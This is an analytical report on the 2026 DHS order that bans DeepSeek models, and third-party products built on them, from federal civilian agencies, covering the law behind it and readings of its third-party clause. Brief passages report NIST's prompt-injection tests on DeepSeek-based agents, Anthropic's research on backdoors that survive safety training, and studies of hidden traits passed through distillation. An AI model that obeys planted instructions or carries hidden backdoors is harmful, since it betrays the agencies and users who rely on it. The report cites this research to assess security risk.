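# The US federal ban on DeepSeek and third-party products built on its models

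## How DeepSeek's models reach government systems, and the law behind the ban

The US federal ban on DeepSeek is a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October 2026. It requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying the Chinese AI company's products and remove them from their information systems. It also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The third-party provision is the hard part to apply, because software that carries another company's name can contain a DeepSeek model. Private businesses and individuals in the United States may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

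### DeepSeek and open-weight models

DeepSeek (Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co.) is a private company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, who also ran the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. It became widely known in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone may download, modify and sell R1 under the MIT licence. In December 2026, the trade site TechNode reported that the models DeepSeek was serving included V4.1 Flash.

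R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware. A language model consists mostly of these parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. A comparatively small program feeds text through the weights and turns the result back into words. When someone runs their own copy, DeepSeek does not see the prompts and cannot disable or recall the copy. However, DeepSeek does not publish its full training data, and nobody can determine everything a model will do by inspecting its weights.

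### Seven routes into an agency

A DeepSeek model can reach an agency in at least seven ways.

| Route | Who runs the servers | Where prompts go | Are DeepSeek's weights present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. DeepSeek's own app or website | DeepSeek | To DeepSeek, in China | Only on DeepSeek's servers |
| 2. DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek | To DeepSeek, in China | Only on DeepSeek's servers |
| 3. US-hosted model | A US provider | To that provider | Yes, on the provider's servers |
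| 4. Weights on the agency's own machines | The agency | Nowhere outside the agency | Yes, on the agency's machines |
| 5. Model embedded in a vendor's product | The vendor, its cloud provider, the agency or DeepSeek | Wherever the vendor's design sends them | Yes, but where depends on the design |
| 6. Derived model | Whoever deploys it | To whoever deploys it | Yes, in altered form |
| 7. Distilled model | Whoever deploys it | To whoever deploys it | Usually not |

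On route 1, an employee types into DeepSeek's own product. On route 2, a program sends text to DeepSeek through its API (application programming interface) and receives text back, perhaps thousands of times a day and with no DeepSeek logo on any screen. Routes 3 and 4 use copies of the model's weights held outside DeepSeek. On route 3, an agency rents a US-hosted model and sends its prompts to an American company under that company's terms. On route 4, the agency runs the weights itself, which it can do on a machine with no internet connection.

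Agencies are most likely to miss route 5. For example, the vendor of a help-desk product that summarises tickets may call DeepSeek's API, rent the model from a US provider or ship the weights inside the installer, and the agency sees the same summary in each case. The vendor can also switch between these arrangements in an update.

Routes 6 and 7 concern a model's origins. A derived model starts from DeepSeek's weights, which a developer may train further on new data, merge with the weights of a compatible model, or compress, for example by storing each number with fewer digits. The result can behave quite differently from the original and have another name, but its weights are still calculated from DeepSeek's.

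A distilled model is instead trained on DeepSeek's answers. The developer puts many questions to the DeepSeek model (the teacher), collects its answers, and trains another model (the student) to produce similar text. The student keeps its own architecture and starts from its own weights, so it need not contain any of the teacher's weights. DeepSeek blurred this distinction when it released six smaller models alongside R1, which it made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's output. None of the six contains R1's weights, but DeepSeek produced them and published them under its own name, which is why the last cell of the table reads "usually not" rather than "no".

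In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI also accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American frontier models by extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Bot Mutiny notes that the DHS order does not cite this advisory. The order states other grounds for its case against DeepSeek.

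A product can combine several of these routes. For example, a vendor's chatbot might run a fine-tuned DeepSeek model on an American cloud, which would involve routes 3, 5 and 6.

Most of DHS's stated reasons for the ban apply only to some of the routes. In the passages that Bot Mutiny reproduces, DHS says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and that DeepSeek-hosted instances collect personal information at sign-up and may fingerprint users. These reasons apply to routes 1 and 2 and to any vendor product that calls DeepSeek's API. DHS also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iOS app, which affect only route 1. Only one reason, that the "models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities," also applies when the weights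 run on an American cloud or an agency's own machine. It applies to a distilled model only if a student model can pick up a flaw from its teacher's answers.

### How the law produces an order

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Before that law, agencies assessed threats to their suppliers individually or in small groups, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) Orders* (2023), the interim rule that applied the law to federal contracts. FASCSA gave this job to a single new council, the Federal Acquisition Security Council. A senior official of the Office of Management and Budget chairs it, and the other members come from DHS, the Departments of Defense, Justice and Commerce, the General Services Administration (GSA, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing) and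 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

A case can begin with a referral from the Council or one of its members, a written request from any US government body, or information the Council finds credible from a private person or company. The Council then investigates. If it concludes that a ban is warranted, it sends a recommendation to the officials who can issue one.

Section 1323 of Title 41 of the US Code, published in govinfo's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, lists what a recommendation must contain. Among other things, the Council must summarise the risk assessment behind it, discuss the less intrusive measures it considered and explain why they were inadequate. It must also provide the information necessary to "positively identify" the sources or articles it recommends excluding or removing. DeepSeek as a company is easy to identify, but it is much harder to see how anyone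 could positively identify every outside product built with DeepSeek's help. But the identification requirement applies to the Council's recommendation, not to the order that follows, so an order with a loosely worded category does not violate this provision on its face.

The Council then notifies any source named in the recommendation. The source has 30 days from receipt to submit information and argument in opposition. The notice stays confidential until an official has issued an order and told the source about it, so neither the public nor a software company whose product contains the source's technology is told during this stage.

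One of three officials then decides, and the law divides the government among them:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security issues orders for civilian agencies, to the extent that the other two do not cover them.
- The Secretary of Defense issues orders for the Defense Department and for national security systems, except those that handle sensitive compartmented information, the classified material that comes from intelligence sources and methods.
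- The Director of National Intelligence issues orders for the intelligence community and for the systems that handle such material, to the extent that the Defense Secretary does not cover them.

The legal categories cut across departments. The contract clause *52.204-30 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023) defines the intelligence community to include offices within the State Department, the Treasury and DHS itself. A national security system can also belong to a civilian agency, for instance if it serves intelligence work or holds classified information, but payroll, finance and other routine administrative systems do not count. The DeepSeek order accordingly excludes national security systems. Congress had already addressed some of these systems in a December 2025 law on DeepSeek in intelligence systems, which Bot Mutiny mentions, citing a TechCrunch report.

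An order can exclude a source or an article from new purchases, remove an article from systems where it is already running, or do both. Agencies must comply. The issuing official must review each order at least once a year and can rescind it. If all three officials issue orders that together exclude a supplier from the whole government, GSA and the other managers of shared contracts must take the supplier off those contracts.

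Section 1323 does not authorise an order based solely on the foreign ownership of a supplier that otherwise qualifies for federal contracts. So DHS could not have banned DeepSeek simply for being Chinese-owned, which helps to explain why the order lists servers, data collection and software flaws.

### Sources and covered articles

Two definitions determine how far an order can reach. One is "source", which means any non-federal supplier or potential supplier of products or services, "at any tier". DeepSeek could therefore be a source without selling directly to an agency, as could a company whose component goes into another component of the product the agency buys. It is less clear whether a firm that only posts free weights online "supplies" those who download them. The contract clause reduces this uncertainty because it forbids products that a banned source has "produced or provided",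 and DeepSeek plainly produced its weights.

Covered article is the term for the things an order can reach. Section 4713 of Title 41, in the August 2026 text of CustomsMobile's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, gives four kinds:

- information technology, including cloud computing services of all types;
- telecommunications equipment and services;
- the processing of controlled unclassified information (sensitive material below the level of classification), on federal or private systems;
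- hardware, systems, devices, software or services with "embedded or incidental" information technology.

All seven routes end in something on this list. A hosted model is a cloud service, downloaded weights with the program that runs them are software, and the fourth kind includes products in which the model has a minor role. The statute alone will therefore rarely settle a dispute about a particular tool, and the argument will be about what DHS chose to name under its very wide power.

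The same section defines supply chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage a covered article, insert an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate the article, in order to surveil or disrupt its use. Of these risks, data extraction applies most naturally to DeepSeek's own servers, and an unwanted function to the model weights. Section 4713 also gives the head of each agency separate power to exclude a risky supplier from particular purchases, after a similar notice and 30-day response period. An agency that doubts whether the DHS order covers a product may therefore have another way to refuse it.

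### Challenging an order in court

Under section 1327, a party has 60 days after being notified of an order to petition the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, the only court that may hear the claim (vLex, *41 U.S.C. § 1327 Judicial Review Procedures*, 2023). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gave contractors the same deadline and court in October 2025. Losing bidders cannot challenge an order through a bid protest, the usual remedy in federal contracting. The court must set aside an order it finds arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the official's powers, without substantial support in the record, or contrary to the required procedure. The government may submit classified evidence to the court.

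The 60 days run from notification, not publication. If DeepSeek received its notice on the date the order bears, its time ran out on 22 September 2026, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. Section 1323 requires the issuing official to notify the sources named in the order, the relevant congressional committees and leaders, and the agency that shares supply chain information across government. An outside vendor that built a product on DeepSeek's weights is none of these, so it may never receive the notification that starts the 60 days, and the wording of section 1327 leaves it doubtful whether it could petition at all.

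### The Acronis order

The first public order under FASCSA came almost seven years after the law was enacted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the order, against the Swiss backup and cybersecurity software maker Acronis AG, on 18 September 2025 on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website. The order had been active since 11 July, and National Law Review's *Order Up* (2025) could find no reason for the delay. The order also gave no reason for the ban. Its SAM.gov entry, which Crowell & Moring's *Off The (Supply) Chain* (2025) reproduces, refers to a notice that Acronis had received and directs readers with clearance to a classified network for more information. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US order to purge Acronis tied to years of scrutiny*, reported that federal oversight of the company had spanned several administrations and concerned its Russian ties.

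That first order was much narrower than the DeepSeek order. It barred Acronis and its affiliates from intelligence community purchases and ordered their products removed from that community's systems and from systems that handle sensitive compartmented information. An ordinary civilian agency could have kept running Acronis backups without breaching it. In practice, the effect spread somewhat further. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) reports that GSA took Acronis off its online store, GSA Advantage, and announced changes to its Multiple Award Schedule contracts.

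A year later, DHS issued a separate Acronis ban for civilian agencies. It signed the order on 31 July 2026, a week after the DeepSeek order, and published it on 30 October. The order gives agencies 180 days to remove the software and covers articles that Acronis supplies indirectly, for example through resellers, according to Wiley's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion and Removal to Civilian Agencies* (2026). Agencies can look for Acronis's software, even when it comes through a reseller, by asking who made each product. That is not enough to comply with the DeepSeek order, which also covers products that other companies built on DeepSeek's models.

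## What the order says and when it took effect

The Federal Register document of 20 October consists of a notice signed by DHS General Counsel James H. Percival II and an appendix containing Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. The order sets out the agencies' duties and DHS's reasons. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued it and copied it to Russell Vought, who runs the Office of Management and Budget.

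### Who must comply, and whose products the order names

Bot Mutiny reports that the order applies to civilian agencies in the executive branch, but not to their national security systems or systems for compartmented intelligence. Congress and the federal courts do not have to comply because they are outside the executive branch, and neither does the Defense Department, which takes its FASCSA orders from its own secretary. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the ban does not cover personal use. The order therefore does not stop civil servants from keeping the DeepSeek app on their personal phones, although their agencies may have stricter rules.

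The DHS order uses three names for DeepSeek, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article on a machine-run news site. Two belong to Hangzhou companies: Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd, and Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd. The third, DeepSeek AG, is puzzling because AG is the German and Swiss abbreviation for a joint-stock company. It may be left over from the paperwork on Acronis AG, which DHS banned a week later, but that is a guess. The order also covers DeepSeek's affiliates, so the third name probably matters little, but anyone who screens suppliers by name would need to search for all three.

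DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer that DHS named, according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026). An agency could thus comply with the order by replacing a DeepSeek model with Moonshot AI's Kimi. Kimi and other Chinese open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen, have also worried national security officials or drawn accusations of illegal distillation.

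### The two duties

The exclusion duty covers new purchases. Agencies must keep DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products out of procurement, "effective immediately after issuance of this Order." Bot Mutiny reports that this includes agency-approved product lists, service provider equipment lists and e-commerce markets. An agency must therefore refuse new contracts with DeepSeek and also delete any catalogue entry through which an employee could order a DeepSeek product.

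The removal duty covers what agencies already run, and it reaches more products. This is where the third-party clause appears.

| | Exclusion | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| What it applies to | New purchases, including product lists and online marketplaces | Agency information technology systems |
| Products of DeepSeek and its affiliates | Covered | Covered |
| Third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" | Not named | Covered |
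| When agencies must act | Immediately after issuance | Immediately after issuance, unless they seek an exception |

The third row matters most for vendors. Bot Mutiny's account, which follows the order clause by clause, applies the third-party clause only to removal. The Associated Press story in SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026) also describes third-party products as something for agencies to remove. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) is less precise. It mentions removal and exclusion together, then describes the third-party clause as extending "the restriction", which could mean either duty or both. Bot Mutiny's more detailed account deserves more weight, but an agency or vendor with money at stake should check the clause's wording in the Federal Register.

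If the clause applies only to removal, an agency could buy a vendor's chatbot built on a DeepSeek model without breaching the exclusion duty, but would have to remove it as soon as it was running on agency systems. A purchasing officer is unlikely to do this on purpose, but the gap could matter in a dispute over whether a purchase was itself a breach, or whether an agency could lawfully reject a bid based on this order alone. The gap is smaller where the vendor's product contains DeepSeek's own weights, because the agency is then arguably buying a DeepSeek product inside another company's.

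DHS also recommended precautions for the period before removal is complete. Agencies "are encouraged" to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, add logging and controls against data exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of data to somewhere outside), and flag unusual activity. Johnson describes these as protection in case DeepSeek's tools have already compromised a network. As worded, they are advice, so an agency that ignores them does not breach the order. They would also work better for some products than others. Traffic monitoring can catch an employee's browser or a vendor's program contacting DeepSeek's servers in China, but a DeepSeek model running on the agency's own machine need not contact any outside server.

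### The risks DHS gives

DHS set out the risks in a section of the appended order headed "Summary of Risks from Source". Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, reported that DHS had cited data protection and the risk of malware, and Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban*, quoted its view that the models "present multiple threat vectors". Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, states instead that the department did not specify the security threats behind the decision. The conflict most likely arose because the document has two parts, and a reader who stopped at the notice would have missed the risks section in the order.

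That section contains the points about Chinese servers, Chinese law, data collection, malware and the iOS app. Most of them support one argument about espionage. If a government employee or vendor types sensitive material into a DeepSeek application, the material goes to a server in China, where the authorities can demand it from the company. They can then combine it with public data and what DeepSeek collected about the user at sign-up, which "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs." Mullin's inclusion of vendors matters because a contractor who pastes agency records into DeepSeek's app causes the same leak from a computer the agency does not own.

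Johnson fairly objects that every major AI model takes in prompts and returns responses, and that some of the privacy concerns could apply equally to American companies' models. DeepSeek differs in where the data goes and who can demand it there.

The case against DeepSeek models on American servers depends on the malware warning, which has little published evidence behind it. In the footnotes, DHS cites the mobile security company NowSecure's study of the iOS app, a report from a House select committee and DeepSeek's own privacy policy, among other sources. The only research cited for the malware sentence is about the iOS app, according to The Stochastic Parrot, and flaws in a phone app are not evidence about the model's weights.

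According to the same article, the footnotes mention neither of two evaluations of DeepSeek's models by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The omission is strange because NIST tested the models themselves. In its 2025 evaluation, it built agents (programs that carry out tasks using a model) and planted malicious instructions in the agents' material. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on the American frontier models it tested. That kind of weakness remains wherever the weights are run, so it would have supported the third-party clause much better than a study of a phone app.

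### When the order took effect

The order's cover gives 24 July 2026 as its original release date, and both duties began immediately. DHS filed the notice for publication 87 days later, on 19 October, as EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) reported. The Federal Register printed it on 20 October. China's Foreign Ministry responded the same day by accusing the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far.

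Johnson gives an earlier starting date, reporting that Mullin's letter ordering the exclusion is dated 26 June. Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes both give 24 July, and Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also describes a July order, so 24 July is the safer date to use. The difference would matter mainly for purchases made in the four weeks between the two dates.

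The reports also disagree about the deadline for requesting exceptions, the written permissions that let an agency keep a covered product. Johnson writes that agencies must submit requests 60 days in advance, but Bot Mutiny quotes the order as allowing requests "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". The quoted wording should take precedence. Counted from 24 July, the 60 days ended on 22 September, almost four weeks before the public could read the order. Agencies that received the order in July would have had the full 60 days, but a software vendor that first learned of the ban in October would have been too late to ask its agency customers to apply.

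Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how the 60 days relate to the July date. An agency that missed the deadline might argue that the 60 days run from publication, which would give it until 19 December 2026. That argument is hard to sustain because the exclusion and removal duties also begin at "issuance". If "issuance" meant publication in October, the ban would have had no force for its first three months, and nothing in the reported text suggests that DHS intended this.

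Late publication seems to be normal for FASCSA orders. According to the dates Morgan Lewis recorded, the intelligence community's Acronis order became public 69 days after it took effect, and DHS's Acronis order became public after 91 days. In each case, agencies had to comply for two or three months before most of their suppliers could have known about the order. The delay is a particular problem for the third-party clause, because an agency may need to ask a vendor which model its product uses, and before October the vendor had no public order showing why the answer mattered.

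### What the order leaves out

DHS did not define "implementations", according to The Stochastic Parrot, which searched all six pages and found no use of the word "weights". The Stochastic Parrot is machine-run and could be wrong, but this claim is easy to check in a short public document, and Bot Mutiny's detailed account does not mention a definition. The missing definition affects nearly every hard case because, in ordinary technical usage, an implementation could be DeepSeek's hosted service, a copy of its model running elsewhere or a piece of its published code. Both Bot Mutiny and Johnson report that the warning about data collection applies to models that DeepSeek itself hosts. DHS therefore seems to have known that other companies host them too, but it did not say whether the third-party clause covers those copies.

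The order also sets no deadline for completing removal. Agencies must remove the products "immediately", yet the advice on monitoring traffic implies that some will still be running for a time. DHS's Acronis order, signed a week later, allows 180 days. Without a deadline, there is no specific day on which an agency becomes late, though one still running a DeepSeek-based product in December 2026 without having asked for an exception would be hard to describe as having acted immediately.

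The third gap is the Federal Acquisition Security Council's evidence. DHS issued the order "following review of the Federal Acquisition Security Council Recommendation and affiliated evidence", but the published document summarizes the risks without including the recommendation. The recommendation had to cover less intrusive measures, and an obvious one would have been to ban DeepSeek's own servers and apps but permit its models on approved American servers. If the Council considered and rejected this, its reasons would help show how far the third-party clause should reach.

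DHS can fill these gaps when it reviews the order, which the law requires it to do by 24 July 2027. It can also issue guidance sooner, and Johnson had already asked DHS and CISA for more details when the news broke.

### Earlier restrictions and known federal use

Agencies had been making their own decisions about DeepSeek since early 2025. That January, the Navy warned its personnel not to use it, and NASA barred it from government devices and networks. The Commerce Department later confirmed to the trade publication FedScoop that it had also blocked DeepSeek, as Johnson recalls. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times. Texas, New York and Virginia imposed restrictions by executive action, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly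 to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

Virginia's order is typical of this first wave. It prohibited state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state-issued devices, contractors from doing so on state equipment, and anyone from doing so over the state's wireless networks. An IT department can enforce most of that by blocking an app and a few web addresses. Those blocks would do little to stop people from using a vendor's cloud service that runs a DeepSeek model in the background.

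In December 2025, Congress passed its law on DeepSeek in intelligence systems. It appears to be the provision that ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, summarises as a ban on "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service" in the intelligence community's national security systems. The provision requires the Director of National Intelligence to develop standards for removal, including from systems that contractors operate, and makes exceptions for national security and research. Its wording is narrower than DHS's. A model that an agency downloaded and ran itself might not count as DeepSeek's "application", and the summary doesn't mention third-party products.

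A parallel text for the Defense Department, also in ETO AGORA, would apply to artificial intelligence developed by DeepSeek, by High-Flyer, the hedge fund of DeepSeek's founder, or by entities associated with High-Flyer. The department would have 30 days from enactment to issue guidance on removing such AI, and contractors could not use it in their defence contracts without a waiver. Because this text applies based on who developed the AI, it clearly covers downloaded DeepSeek weights. DHS's third-party clause depends instead on how another company developed its product, which is often much harder to find out.

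There is little public information about how much DeepSeek software these bans have displaced. The best-known case comes from the Defense Department, which the DHS order does not cover. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that Pentagon employees had connected their work computers to DeepSeek's Chinese servers for at least two days before the department moved to block access. For civilian agencies, neither Johnson nor Bot Mutiny counts the systems or contracts affected, and the agencies may not know how many vendor products contain a DeepSeek model.

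The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found the same difficulty in the wider economy. Its joint report of 20 November 2026 concluded that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. One group of its recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". The report compares these models to equipment from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars.

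## Deciding whether a product was developed using DeepSeek

Agencies must remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", and DHS did not define the last word. There are at least three ways to read the clause:

- On the narrow reading, it covers a product that connects to DeepSeek's own services, such as its API.
- On the middle reading, it covers a product that runs DeepSeek's weights, original or derived, on anyone's servers.
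- On the broad reading, it covers a product if anyone used DeepSeek at any stage of making it, for example to train another model or to write code.

The middle reading best fits the order as a whole, but the broad reading is closer to the literal words, and most of the risks DHS cites come from the servers that the narrow reading targets.

### What the words can mean

A product can be "developed using" DeepSeek without containing it. Some news reports blur this point. The Korea Times wrote of third-party products "using DeepSeek implementations", which drops "developed" and so shifts the test from how a product was made to how it works now. Bot Mutiny quotes the full phrase but also paraphrases it as products "built on" DeepSeek implementations, which suggests that the products still contain a DeepSeek model. The difference could decide a case in which a vendor prototyped a chatbot on R1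 in 2025 and switched to an American model before selling it. The vendor developed that chatbot at least partly using DeepSeek, but the finished product doesn't use DeepSeek.

"Implementation" has two common meanings in software. Programmers use it for working code, as opposed to the idea that the code carries out, so a DeepSeek implementation is code that DeepSeek made. IT departments use it for a customer's installation of a supplier's product, as in "an SAP implementation", so a DeepSeek implementation is anybody's deployment of DeepSeek, including one on an American cloud. Neither meaning covers an idea that someone takes from a DeepSeek research paper and codes independently.

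Federal purchasing rules allow an open-ended category like this one. The contract clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act Orders* (2023) defines a FASCSA order as one that removes "covered articles" from agency systems or excludes "named sources or named covered articles" from purchases. The definition uses the word "named" only for exclusions, which may be why DHS applied only the removal duty to the third-party category, since that category names no product.

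### The narrow reading: products that connect to DeepSeek

A vendor running a DeepSeek model on American servers would probably argue for the narrow reading, in which "DeepSeek implementations" means the systems DeepSeek itself operates. It would say the order's concerns about Chinese servers, Chinese law, sign-up data and leaked prompts all depend on a connection to those systems.

This reading fits FASCSA's definitions easily, since DeepSeek can be a source without selling directly to an agency and data extraction is one of the statute's supply chain risks. It would also give the clause a practical effect, because the agency would have to remove the vendor's whole product, not merely block the DeepSeek service behind it.

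The main difficulty is that DHS limited its warning about the collection of personal information to models that DeepSeek hosts, as Johnson reported, but put no such limit in the third-party clause. Lawyers usually presume that such an omission is deliberate.

The narrow reading is also odd because it makes the outcome depend on whose name is on the product. An agency that downloads R1 and runs it on its own machine is running a DeepSeek product and must remove it, but the agency could keep the same file on the same machine if a vendor installed it inside a product with the vendor's name on it. Nothing in DHS's reasons explains why the vendor's label would make the file safer.

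### The middle reading: products that run DeepSeek's weights

The middle reading avoids that result because it treats identical weights alike. It also matches how IT departments use "implementation" and how software companies talk about developing an application with a model they have rented or downloaded.

Of the stated risks, only the malware warning supports covering products that run DeepSeek's weights on other companies' servers. A flaw in the weights would be present on any server that runs them. It could also survive some changes to the weights, which is a reason to include derived models. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that a backdoor they had planted in a language model could persist through later safety training.

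FASCSA supports this reading more strongly, because covered articles include products where the model plays only a minor role, and DeepSeek produced the weights even if the vendor got them from an American website. The middle reading is also practical, because a vendor should be able to establish which weights its current product runs.

DHS wrote about "the models themselves" as something separate from the servers and the app, and a model consists mostly of its weights. This weakens any objection based on The Stochastic Parrot's finding that the order never uses the word "weights".

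The objection about evidence is more serious. If the malware warning is the main reason to include models on American servers, much of the clause's scope depends on a risk for which DHS cited only research on a phone app. The Federal Acquisition Security Council's unpublished recommendation to DHS may contain better evidence.

The middle reading also leaves unclear when a derived model stops counting, because the order gives no percentage or other test. A compressed version of R1 is plainly still DeepSeek's model, but if a developer averages R1's weights with those of a compatible model and then trains the result for months, its behaviour may owe little to DeepSeek. A cautious agency would include every model whose weights were calculated from DeepSeek's, because whether they were is a question of fact.

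### The broad reading: DeepSeek anywhere in the making

The broad reading takes "developed using" literally. It would cover both a model trained on DeepSeek's answers and a payroll program whose author asked DeepSeek to write a few functions.

DHS's reasons give some support to reading the ban as covering products whose developers used DeepSeek as a tool. Its warning about leaked prompts extends to vendors, so it applies to a programmer who pastes an agency's code into DeepSeek's app while developing a product. FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk, in section 4713 of Title 41, also covers manipulation of an article's design and production, so the law does not limit DHS to dangers in the finished product. Code written by DeepSeek's models can introduce such a risk during development. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that R1 was more likely to write code with severe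 flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

Removing a product is a poor remedy for leaked prompts, because deleting it does not retrieve agency code that a programmer has already pasted into DeepSeek. Removal makes more sense if DeepSeek wrote flawed code that is still running, although an agency could also review and repair that code.

The more fundamental problem is that the broad reading has no natural limit. People have posted DeepSeek's answers across the web since January 2025, and companies train models on web text, so an American model could have learned from some of those answers without its developer knowing. Vendors may also have no record of which programmers used which assistant. An agency could not identify everything with DeepSeek in its history, so it could not remove it all "immediately", as the order requires.

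Agencies could make the broad reading sensible by limiting it to deliberate and substantial use, such as when a developer chooses to train a model on a large set of DeepSeek's answers. But the clause has no words like "deliberate" or "substantial", so agencies would be writing the limit themselves, and each could draw it differently.

### Eight kinds of product

The table shows how the three readings of the third-party clause apply to eight kinds of product. The last kind has two rows because the results differ for published methods and published code.

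| Product | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that calls DeepSeek's API | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Chatbot on a US-hosted model | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Search product with DeepSeek as one option | Only if the option connects to DeepSeek | Covered while the option is available | Covered |
| US company's further-trained version of R1 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
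| Llama or Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 | Not covered by this clause | Not covered by this clause | Covered |
| US model partly trained on DeepSeek's outputs | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Software whose code a DeepSeek model helped write | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Product that uses only DeepSeek's published methods | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
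| Product that includes DeepSeek's open-source libraries | Not covered by this clause | Not covered by this clause | Covered |

Only the API tool is covered under all three readings. A product that borrows only a published method is very likely outside the ban. Moonshot AI, for example, designed its Kimi K2 model along similar lines to DeepSeek-V3 but trained its own weights, so the model is Moonshot's own implementation of an architectural idea.

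Whether the chatbot and the further-trained model count as developed using DeepSeek depends on the choice between the narrow and middle readings. A clear example of a further-trained model is R1 1776, which Perplexity, an American search company, released in February 2025. Perplexity made it by training R1 to answer questions on topics that the Chinese government censors. The middle reading covers R1 1776 because Perplexity started from DeepSeek's weights. DHS's reasons do not mention censorship, though an agency that thinks censorship was the only problem with R1 might regard this version as repaired.

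In early 2025, Perplexity's search product let users choose R1 from among several models and ran it on American servers. It isn't obvious that a vendor "developed" a search product using DeepSeek if it only added DeepSeek to a menu. The clause more plausibly covers the part of the service that answers with R1. On the narrow and middle readings, the vendor could comply by removing R1 for federal customers. Hiding the menu entry would not be enough if the product still automatically sent some questions to R1.

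An agency should check the rest of the removal duty before it debates the third-party clause. For example, the middle reading of that clause does not cover the distilled Llama and Qwen models, because they contain none of R1's weights. But the order separately covers DeepSeek's own products, which include these models, so a vendor gains little by showing that its "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama" began as a Meta model.

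If an American company had done the same distillation, only the broad reading would cover the result. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron models are an example. According to its 2025 technical report, Nvidia made them by altering the architecture of Meta's Llama models and training them on data that included reasoning written by R1. They contain no DeepSeek weights and need no connection to DeepSeek. But the DeepSeek material was a deliberate and important part of their training, so the case for covering them under the broad reading is much stronger than it would be for an American model that picked up a few R1 answers from the web.

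A student model can still copy a teacher's visible mistakes, such as a false answer or an insecure way of writing code. Hidden traits seem harder to pass on. In a 2025 study of "subliminal learning", Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student could acquire a teacher's preferences from apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same base model, or closely matched ones, and generally failed otherwise. R1 and Llama have different bases, which is some reason to worry less about a Llama model trained on R1's answers than about a derived model, although flaws could still be passed on in other ways.

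The FAR clause forbids contractors to "provide or use as part of the performance of the contract" anything that an applicable order prohibits. A contractor who uses DeepSeek's API to write code for an agency might therefore breach the contract by using the service, even if the finished code falls outside the third-party clause. The scope of "use" is unsettled. After the first Acronis order, National Law Review noted that contractors could only speculate about it until the officials who write the FAR addressed the question.

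The order may also cover DeepSeek's software libraries. In early 2025 the company published several pieces of code that make large models run faster, including FlashMLA and DeepGEMM, and other developers have built them into widely used software for running models. This code is literally a DeepSeek implementation, arguably more so than a chatbot is, and it may also count as a DeepSeek product. Yet it sends nothing to China, anyone can inspect its source code, and it can help to run models that have no other connection with DeepSeek. An agency that applied the order to this code might have to remove software that runs American models. DHS probably did not intend this, but the reported text contains no exception for such code.

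If only the broad reading covers a product, an agency could reasonably record what the vendor disclosed and ask CISA, which reviews requests for exceptions, before removing anything important. If the middle reading also covers it, waiting would be risky, because an agency that kept a US-hosted model would be relying on the narrow reading, which fits the order's text least well.

### How other bans draw the line

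Other US bans show that DHS could have written a clearer clause. Some name the application they ban, some depend on who developed the technology, and some depend on how important the banned part is to the product.

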